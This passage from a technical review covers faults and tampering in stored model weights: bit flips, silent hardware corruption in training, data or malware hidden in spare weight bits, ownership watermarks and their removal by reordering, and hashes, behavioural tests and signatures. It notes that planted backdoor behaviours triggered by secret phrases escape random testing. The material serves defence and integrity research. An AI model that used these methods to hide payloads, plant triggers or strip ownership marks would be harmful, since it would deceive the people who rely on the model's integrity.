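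A damaged model can keep most of its accuracy on a multiple-choice test while behaving very differently. At least 14 of the flips in Llama-2-7B made it give the same answer to more than half of the questions but lowered its accuracy by less than a tenth. Monitoring the distribution of answers may reveal faults that a benchmark score misses. Wang and colleagues changed the bits only in software, so their results show what a flip would do, not how easily someone could cause one.

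### Protecting stored weights

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, or 12.5 per cent, so it can correct any single flipped bit in a group and detect any two. It stops most isolated accidental bit flips before they reach the model, but it cannot correct every pattern of several flips.

Range checks take less computation. If all the weights in a layer lie between −1 and 1, software can immediately reject a weight of 7 × 10³⁶. But a range check cannot detect damage that leaves the weights within their normal range, such as a super weight set to zero or the flips that Guo and colleagues chose.

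A checksum summarizes a group of weights in a few bits, so a later mismatch shows that something has changed. Because the summary is much shorter than the data, some combinations of errors leave it unchanged. The system also needs a way to recover after it detects an error. The checksum method RADAR suppresses any group of weights with a mismatch instead of restoring it. This can work for a few faults. But when faults touched nearly every group in Liu and Chen's random tests, RADAR suppressed so much of the model that every trial failed.

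Rotation, which engineers already use before rounding, makes faults less harmful, though it does not detect them. It spreads a large input across many channels, so no single weight multiplies the whole input. In Llama-2-7B, the input to the weight with the critical flip peaked at 9.44. Spread evenly over 4,096 channels, it would add only 9.44/√4,096 ≈ 0.15 to each.

Liu and Chen compared their rotation method, RoR, with RADAR, with a general-purpose rotation called QuaRot, and with FaR, which redistributes important connections. The table shows the ranges of overhead for four models on an Nvidia H200 processor, and the failure rate of Qwen2.5-7B under random flips, which was 3.4 per cent without a defence.

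| Defence | Extra storage | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time per generated token | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaR | 1.4% | 149 to 759% | 51 to 221% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.05% | 2 to 5% | −1 to 131% | 100% |
| QuaRot | 0.02 to 0.10% | 14 to 68% | 4 to 15% | 0% |
| RoR | 0.10 to 0.58% | 5 to 14% | 0.5 to 10% | 0% |

RADAR's overhead varies so much because the model has to recheck its weights for every token. Reading a long prompt involves so much other arithmetic that the check adds little time, but generating one token does not. Liu and Chen had to adapt FaR and RADAR, which were designed for other hardware, so better implementations might be faster.

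A true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent could still produce no failures in 1,000 trials. Llama-2-7B failed only once without a defence, so its zero failures with the defence are weak evidence that the defence works. The drop in its worst perplexity, from 934 to 6.36 on the same random flips, is stronger evidence.

Rotation also helped against deliberately chosen bit flips. Without a defence, eight models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With RoR, two small models passed it after 79 and 99 flips, and the other six had not passed it after 100 flips. QuaRot did about as well on the five largest models, so most of the benefit there comes from rotation itself rather than RoR's particular design. Neither method protects embeddings, normalization parameters or scales in these tests, so a complete defence also needs error correction or frequent checks for those values.

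### Silent errors in data centres

Hardware can also calculate a wrong result from correct weights. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the hardware reports no error. A single wrong calculation during inference affects at most the rest of one answer, whereas a corrupted stored weight affects every answer until someone reloads the model. During training, a wrong calculation can change the weights through an update, although later training may undo the change.

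Most hardware failures are not silent. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours while training large models on 16,000 graphics processors. Xia and colleagues cite an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks. On these figures, silent errors are 60 to 120 times rarer than the failures Meta reported, though the two systems differ.

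The faulty processor is hard to find. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), which also describes training at ByteDance, reports that defects often appear as hardware ages and that they depend heavily on the data. A processor can pass a general stress test and still fail on a particular training input. Error-correcting memory does not catch these faults because they arise in the processor's logic. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for silent corruption while training continues, and draws on 35 million hours of processor time.

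Real faults also have more varied effects than flipping a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a modern graphics processor for more than three million simulator hours. Some faults turned results into zero, infinity or NaN, and most of those that flipped bits flipped more than one. Experiments that flip one bit at a time therefore cover only part of what faulty hardware does.

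Xia and colleagues tested which errors last by flipping four random bits in each of 100,000 values in 1 per cent of the training steps of two small language models. Errors in the feed-forward blocks caused the largest immediate jumps in loss, but later training mostly removed them. Errors in the attention queries and keys barely changed the loss at first, yet left the largest difference at the end. They changed which tokens the model attended to, which affected later updates without making any value noticeably large. Monitoring only for sudden jumps in the loss can therefore miss the most lasting damage.

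*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study on real faulty hardware, found that the harm from corruption correlates strongly with how stable training is and where the model is in the loss landscape.

Xia and colleagues designed a defence, TrainSDC, that computes queries and keys twice and compares the results. It also compares the size of the running vector across processors, which exposes many of the other errors. To protect gradients, it multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before computing them and divides them by 2¹⁵ afterwards. This helps because the exponent of a small gradient contains more zeros, and flipping a zero to a one makes the value larger. For a gradient of 0.000001, flipping exponent bit 4 multiplies it by 65,536. After scaling, that bit is 1, so the same flip makes the gradient smaller. The highest exponent bit is still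 0, so scaling cannot protect against every flip.

TrainSDC was tested on a Llama model with a billion parameters, with a fault injected in nearly every one of about 800 training steps. The table shows how much the faults raised perplexity.

| Protection | Extra time | 10 corrupted values per fault | 100,000 corrupted values per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.04 | Training failed |
| Check for infinity and NaN | About 0% | 4.04 | 28.6 |
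| Checks on attention | 7.65% | 4.07 | 25.4 |
| Check on the size of updates | 12.1% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The check on updates comes from *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). The check worked better against the larger faults, probably because they are easier to detect. TrainSDC took 6.76 per cent more time on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the extra time depends on the architecture.

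The rises in perplexity are proportionally small. Xia and colleagues trained the model from random weights on only about 100 million tokens, and the reported changes in loss imply that its perplexity was still around 230. A rise of 4.04 is less than 2 per cent of that. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how faults would affect a well-trained model.

The injected faults were also temporary. When TrainSDC detected an error, it repeated the step without the fault. A defective processor may make the same mistake each time it receives the same data, so computing a result twice on that processor could give the same wrong answer both times. To find the defective processor, ByteDance's diagnosis system uses this repeatability and reruns the exact workload and data that triggered the failure. *SDCs in the Wild* reports that the system has mitigated 40 incidents in production.

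## What can be hidden in a model's parameters, and how can it be detected or removed?

Many of the bits in a trained weight affect the network so little that someone can set them freely. An owner can use these bits to mark a model, and an attacker can use them to hide a file in one. But anyone who receives the model can also overwrite what the sender put there.

### Spare digits

A float32 weight has 23 mantissa bits. If we replace the lowest 21 with arbitrary data, the sign, the exponent and the top two mantissa bits stay the same, so the weight changes by less than 25 per cent. For example, a weight of 0.02 stays between 0.0195 and 0.0234. With random data, the typical change is about 7 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent in the earlier example of 4-bit rounding. A network that tolerates 4-bit rounding should also tolerate having these bits replaced.

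Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, measured how much data can be hidden in ten models that sort malware into ten families. They wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* into the lowest n bits of the weights and raised n until accuracy dropped by 1 per cent. The model's capacity, the largest n before that drop, ranged from 19 to 27 bits per 32-bit weight. The table shows some of the results, including two for InceptionV3, an image classifier whose final layers they retrained for this task.

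| Model | Accuracy | Free bits | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed-forward network | 84.2% | 19 | Down 1% at 20 bits, then a steep fall |
| Logistic regression | 87.2% | 22 | Down about 2% at 23 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 78% | 24 | Down about 4% at 25, collapse at 26 |
| InceptionV3, retrained layers | 90.0% | 25 | Slightly lower at 26, then larger drops |
| InceptionV3, pretrained layers | 90.0% | 14 | Down about 1% at 15, steep fall at 16 |

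The collapse is abrupt because each additional mantissa bit overwritten doubles the possible change in every weight, which roughly quadruples the expected rise in loss. From the 24th bit on, the data also overwrite part of the exponent, so a weight can change several-fold.

The highest figure, 27 bits, comes from a support vector machine, a classifier that is not a neural network. Overwriting 27 bits replaces four exponent bits, so a coefficient of 0.02 could become anything from 0.00003 to almost 2. A classifier would probably not keep its accuracy under such changes, so this figure needs confirmation.

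Capacity also depends on how much accuracy we are willing to lose. Zhang, Li and colleagues had tested the small feed-forward network earlier, in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023), and counted 21 free bits instead of 19 because accuracy stayed above 80 per cent up to that point. They also tested a transformer classifier, which worked perfectly with 24 bits overwritten and failed at 25.

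Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, overwrote bits with zeros instead of data and found 18 to 24 free bits per weight in nine image networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Zeros make every weight slightly smaller, which partly amounts to rescaling the whole network, so this test is not quite the same as storing a file. The paper's text and summary table give different original accuracies for most of the networks. InceptionV3 had 20 free bits in this test, but Agrawal and colleagues found 14 in its pretrained layers, so the architecture alone does not determine the number.

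Storing weights with fewer bits removes most of this space for hidden data. If 18 to 24 of a float32 weight's 32 bits are free, the network needs only the other 8 to 14. A bfloat16 weight corresponds to the top 16 bits of a float32 weight, so 2 to 8 of its bits are free. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 20 free bits per float32 weight could hold 17.5 gigabytes. The same model in bfloat16 would have 4 free bits per weight, which could hold 3.5 gigabytes.

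A model stored at 4 bits per weight has hardly any room for hidden data. Writing data into the lowest bit moves about half the weights by a full rounding step D, which adds D²/2 to the average squared error. Rounding alone gives D²/12, so the total becomes seven times as large. Going by the earlier HQQ results for Llama 3.1 8B, that would raise the loss by about 0.4, more than rounding to about 3 bits does. A file that occupies only a small share of the weights would still do little harm.

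### Can anyone see hidden data?

Hidden data are hard to detect without a clean copy of the model for comparison, because the low bits of trained weights look almost random, and so do encrypted data.

A model's parameters can even hide another network. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) trained the weights of ResNet50, an image classifier, to perform a public task in their normal order and a second task when rearranged into a secret order. The network classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 94.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.5 per cent when trained on that task alone.

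Guo, Wu and Weinberger proved that deciding whether any reordering of a network's weights performs a given second task is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Particular cases could still be easy. Finding such a reordering would not prove that someone had hidden a network there, because the same researchers found that networks trained only on the public task could often do well on another task after a suitable reordering.

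A hidden file does nothing until another program extracts and uses it. File formats that store only numbers, with no executable code, therefore remove one common route for an attack. Researchers have also planted hidden behaviours by changing a model's weights, including some that appear only after quantization.

### How an ownership mark works

An ownership watermark is a short string of bits that an owner writes into the weights and can later read back with a secret key. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Hiding Data Hiding*, describe an early method by Uchida and colleagues, who trained a network to do its task and carry a watermark at the same time. A simple version works like this:

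1. The owner chooses the bits and uses a secret key to generate a list of random signs, +1 or −1, for each bit.
2. For each bit, the owner multiplies the weights of a chosen layer by the signs and adds up the products. The sum, s, is called a projection.
3. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes each projection above zero for a 1 and below zero for a 0.
4. To check a suspect model, the owner recomputes the projections from the key and reads each positive one as a 1 and each negative one as a 0. If the share of correct bits exceeds a threshold, the mark counts as present.

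With y = +1 for a 1 and y = −1 for a 0, the loss in step 3 is

total loss = task loss + c · Σ ln(1 + e^(−y·s))

where c sets the strength of the watermark term.

Suppose each bit uses 10,000 weights of typical size 0.02. Before marking, the signed weights mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 0.02 × √10,000 = 2 or −2. To move a sum from 2 to −2, the owner has to shift each weight by only 0.0004, or 2 per cent of its typical size. Noise with σ = 0.002 typically changes each weight by five times as much, but these changes mostly cancel, so the sum typically moves by only 0.2. The owner's shifts all push the sum in the same direction, so they can write a mark that random noise of this size is unlikely to erase.

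### Do the marks survive?

*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) omits the training term and adds the shifts directly to weights expected to remain stable. It repeats each 32-bit mark across many weight matrices and counts larger projections more heavily when reading each bit.

The method is designed for models that several developers modify in turn. In the main test, the original developer marked a model, and three later contributors each fine-tuned all of its weights and added their own mark. All four marks remained fully readable at every stage. This held for three models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and for medical, legal and mathematical data. In a separate test, one model held marks from 12 users without any errors, so adding a new mark did not overwrite the old ones.

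The table shows how much of the mark survived other changes. Guessing would get about 50 per cent of the bits right.

| Change to the marked model | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|
| LoRA and four other light forms of fine-tuning | 100% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 100% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | Just over 90% |
| Setting a random 40% of weights to zero | 100% |
| Setting a random 60% of weights to zero | 84 to 100% |
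| Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 | 91% |
| Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 | 78% |

The most severe of these changes would probably ruin the model too, since removing just the smaller half of LLaMA-7B's weights seriously damaged it.

Adding a mark changed the smallest model's average score on three benchmarks by at most 0.1 points. But that average was only about 47.5 per cent, and guessing would score about 42, so the tests were unlikely to reveal any damage.

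Two older methods, EmMark and ELLMark, did worse in the same tests. After one round of fine-tuning, the bits recovered with EmMark were no more accurate than guesses. ELLMark still recovered 84 to 88 per cent of bits correctly, but invalid keys, from people with no claim to the model, also scored high. On a model with four marks, ELLMark recovered an average of 80 per cent of the bits with correct keys and 77 per cent with invalid ones. With a threshold of 75 per cent, ELLMark accepted 176 of 200 invalid keys, while LineageMark accepted one.

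One false match in 200 is about what chance would produce. If each bit has an even chance of matching, at least 24 of 32 will match about 0.35 per cent of the time. The invalid keys in this test were random, but a dishonest claimant could try several hundred keys on a published model and would probably find one that passes. An owner should therefore register the key, or a fingerprint of it, before releasing the model. Longer marks also help, because with 128 bits and the same 75 per cent threshold, the chance of a random match falls below one in 100 million.

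*EditMark* (2025), which writes its mark by model editing, also reports that the mark stayed largely intact after one epoch of LoRA fine-tuning and partly survived quantization. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports resistance to pruning, and its tests also include 4-bit and 8-bit storage, fine-tuning and collusion. In collusion, customers with differently marked copies average their weights to remove the marks. In the earlier example, if one copy has a projection of −2 and nine others have 2, the average is 1.6, so the first copy's marked bit is lost.

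These results all come from the methods' own developers, and LineageMark's largest model has only 1.3 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that a mark can survive ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it can survive a determined attempt to remove it.

### Cleaning a model

Data hidden in digits the network does not need are easy to erase. Converting a float32 model to bfloat16 discards the lowest 16 bits of every weight, along with anything stored there. Random noise or a new round of quantization can also erase the data, provided it changes the weights by more than the differences that encode the data.

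*(A)iSpy* (2026) tested whether setting the smallest digits of every weight to zero destroys hidden data, using cut-offs from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. One copy of each model had data hidden in digits of about 10⁻⁶, and another had the same kind of data encoded at a larger scale. Once the cut-off reached 10⁻⁶, about half the bits in the small-scale data were wrong, which is no better than guessing. The larger-scale data had no errors at any cut-off.

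Spreading each bit over many weights makes the hidden data even harder to remove. In the example with 10,000 weights per bit, noise with σ = 0.02, as large as the weights themselves, would still leave about 84 per cent of the bits correct. Noise would therefore destroy the model long before it erased the mark. However, this redundancy uses up nearly all the capacity, so it suits an ownership mark better than a large hidden file. At 10,000 weights per bit, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold only about 88 kilobytes, compared with 17.5 gigabytes in the spare digits of its float32 weights.

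Reordering a network's units can erase hidden data, even if it is stored redundantly, without adding noise. The weights keep their values but move to new positions, so a program that reads the old positions gets nonsense. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, used this method to clean TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. They also reordered the entries of the running vector that passes through all the layers, so every weight matrix changed. Their method erased the hidden data in every trial, even when the data had error correction.

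An earlier method, NeuPerm, reordered units only within separate parts of the network. It never removed data from the token embeddings, the table of vectors that represent the vocabulary, and it removed error-corrected data from the attention queries in only 77 per cent of trials. TinyLlama has four groups of attention heads in each layer, so a random shuffle often leaves some groups in place. Wood and Stringer avoid this by using only shuffles that move every item.

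Reordering would leave the outputs unchanged if computers used exact arithmetic, but adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. TinyLlama's top-ranked token changed at about 1.3 per cent of positions, and many of these changes may come from ties that bfloat16 rounding creates. The KL divergence from the original TinyLlama was at most 0.0006, lower than for any of the three mild forms of quantization that Wood and Stringer used for comparison, including two at 8 bits. In the larger GPT-OSS-20B, the top token changed at about 3 per cent of positions.

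The same operation should defeat LineageMark, because its key identifies weights by position. After a full reordering, the key would select an effectively random set of weights and recover only about half the bits correctly, as expected by chance. Zhang, Xu and Zhu did not test resistance to reordering. An owner with a copy of the original model could match the units, restore their order and read the mark. But LineageMark is meant to work without the original, so this would give up one of its main advantages.

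Reordering does not remove planted behaviour, because it preserves everything the network computes. Rounding and noise are also unreliable ways to remove it, since any change small enough to keep the model useful may also keep the behaviour.

### Hashes and behavioural tests

A user can check whether a model has changed by comparing either its files or its behaviour. To compare files, the user can compute a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file produces a seemingly unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Cryptographic hashes are therefore far more reliable than the short checksums that detect memory faults.

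A hash of a model's file cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Rounding the model to 8 bits, reordering its units and saving it in another file format all change the hash. A behavioural test accepts such changes because it compares answers, token probabilities or benchmark scores and allows for small differences. But it can miss a harmful change that does not affect the model's outputs on the test questions.

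| What happened to the model | Hash | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| One low bit of one weight flipped | Fails | Passes |
| Someone rounded the weights to 8 bits | Fails | Usually passes |
| Someone reordered the units | Fails | Passes |
| Someone hid a file in spare digits | Fails | Passes |
| Someone set a super weight to zero | Fails | Fails |
| Someone planted a behaviour that few prompts trigger | Fails | Usually passes |
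| The publisher's original file already contained hidden data | Passes | Passes |

Wood and Stringer's results show that a behavioural test reveals little about hidden files. They stored an image file of about 700 kilobytes in the order of Mistral 7B's units. The model's KL divergence from the original was 0.0019 with the file and 0.0016 after they cleaned the model. Random reorderings that stored nothing averaged 0.0018, so no threshold on this measure could separate the copy with the file from the others.

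Finding rare behaviours through random testing takes many prompts. If a modified model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a prompt. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 30,000 prompts. If the behaviour depends on a secret phrase, even millions of ordinary prompts may not trigger it.

The two checks work best in sequence. A user can first compare the original file's hash with the published one, then round or convert the file themselves if needed and run behavioural tests on the result. A matching hash rules out tampering before the conversion, so the user only has to test for ordinary compression damage.

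### Signatures and provenance records

A hash is useful only if the user gets the correct one, and an attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash next to it. The publisher can guard against this by signing the hash with a private key. Anyone can then check the digital signature with the matching public key, and an attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a different file. Users still need a trustworthy way to learn which public key belongs to the publisher.

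A signature covers only one exact file, but models usually pass through several versions. A provenance record connects these versions by listing each one's hash, the hash of its parent model, the program and settings that produced it, and any data used. Whoever made each version signs its entry, so a user can trace a 4-bit model back to the original even though the two files have different hashes.

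Rounding every weight to the nearest storable value is easy to verify because it always gives the same result, so anyone with the parent model can repeat the step and compare hashes. Fine-tuning is harder to verify because processors may add numbers in a different order when the step is repeated, producing slightly different weights. A checker therefore has to accept small differences, which someone could use to hide data.

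A valid signature shows who vouches for a model but doesn't show that the model is safe. If an attacker tampered with the training data, the publisher may sign a harmful model in good faith, and every entry in the model's record may be accurate. Someone who steals a model can also discard its signature and record. The owner then has to rely on evidence in the weights, such as a watermark that has survived the thief's changes.
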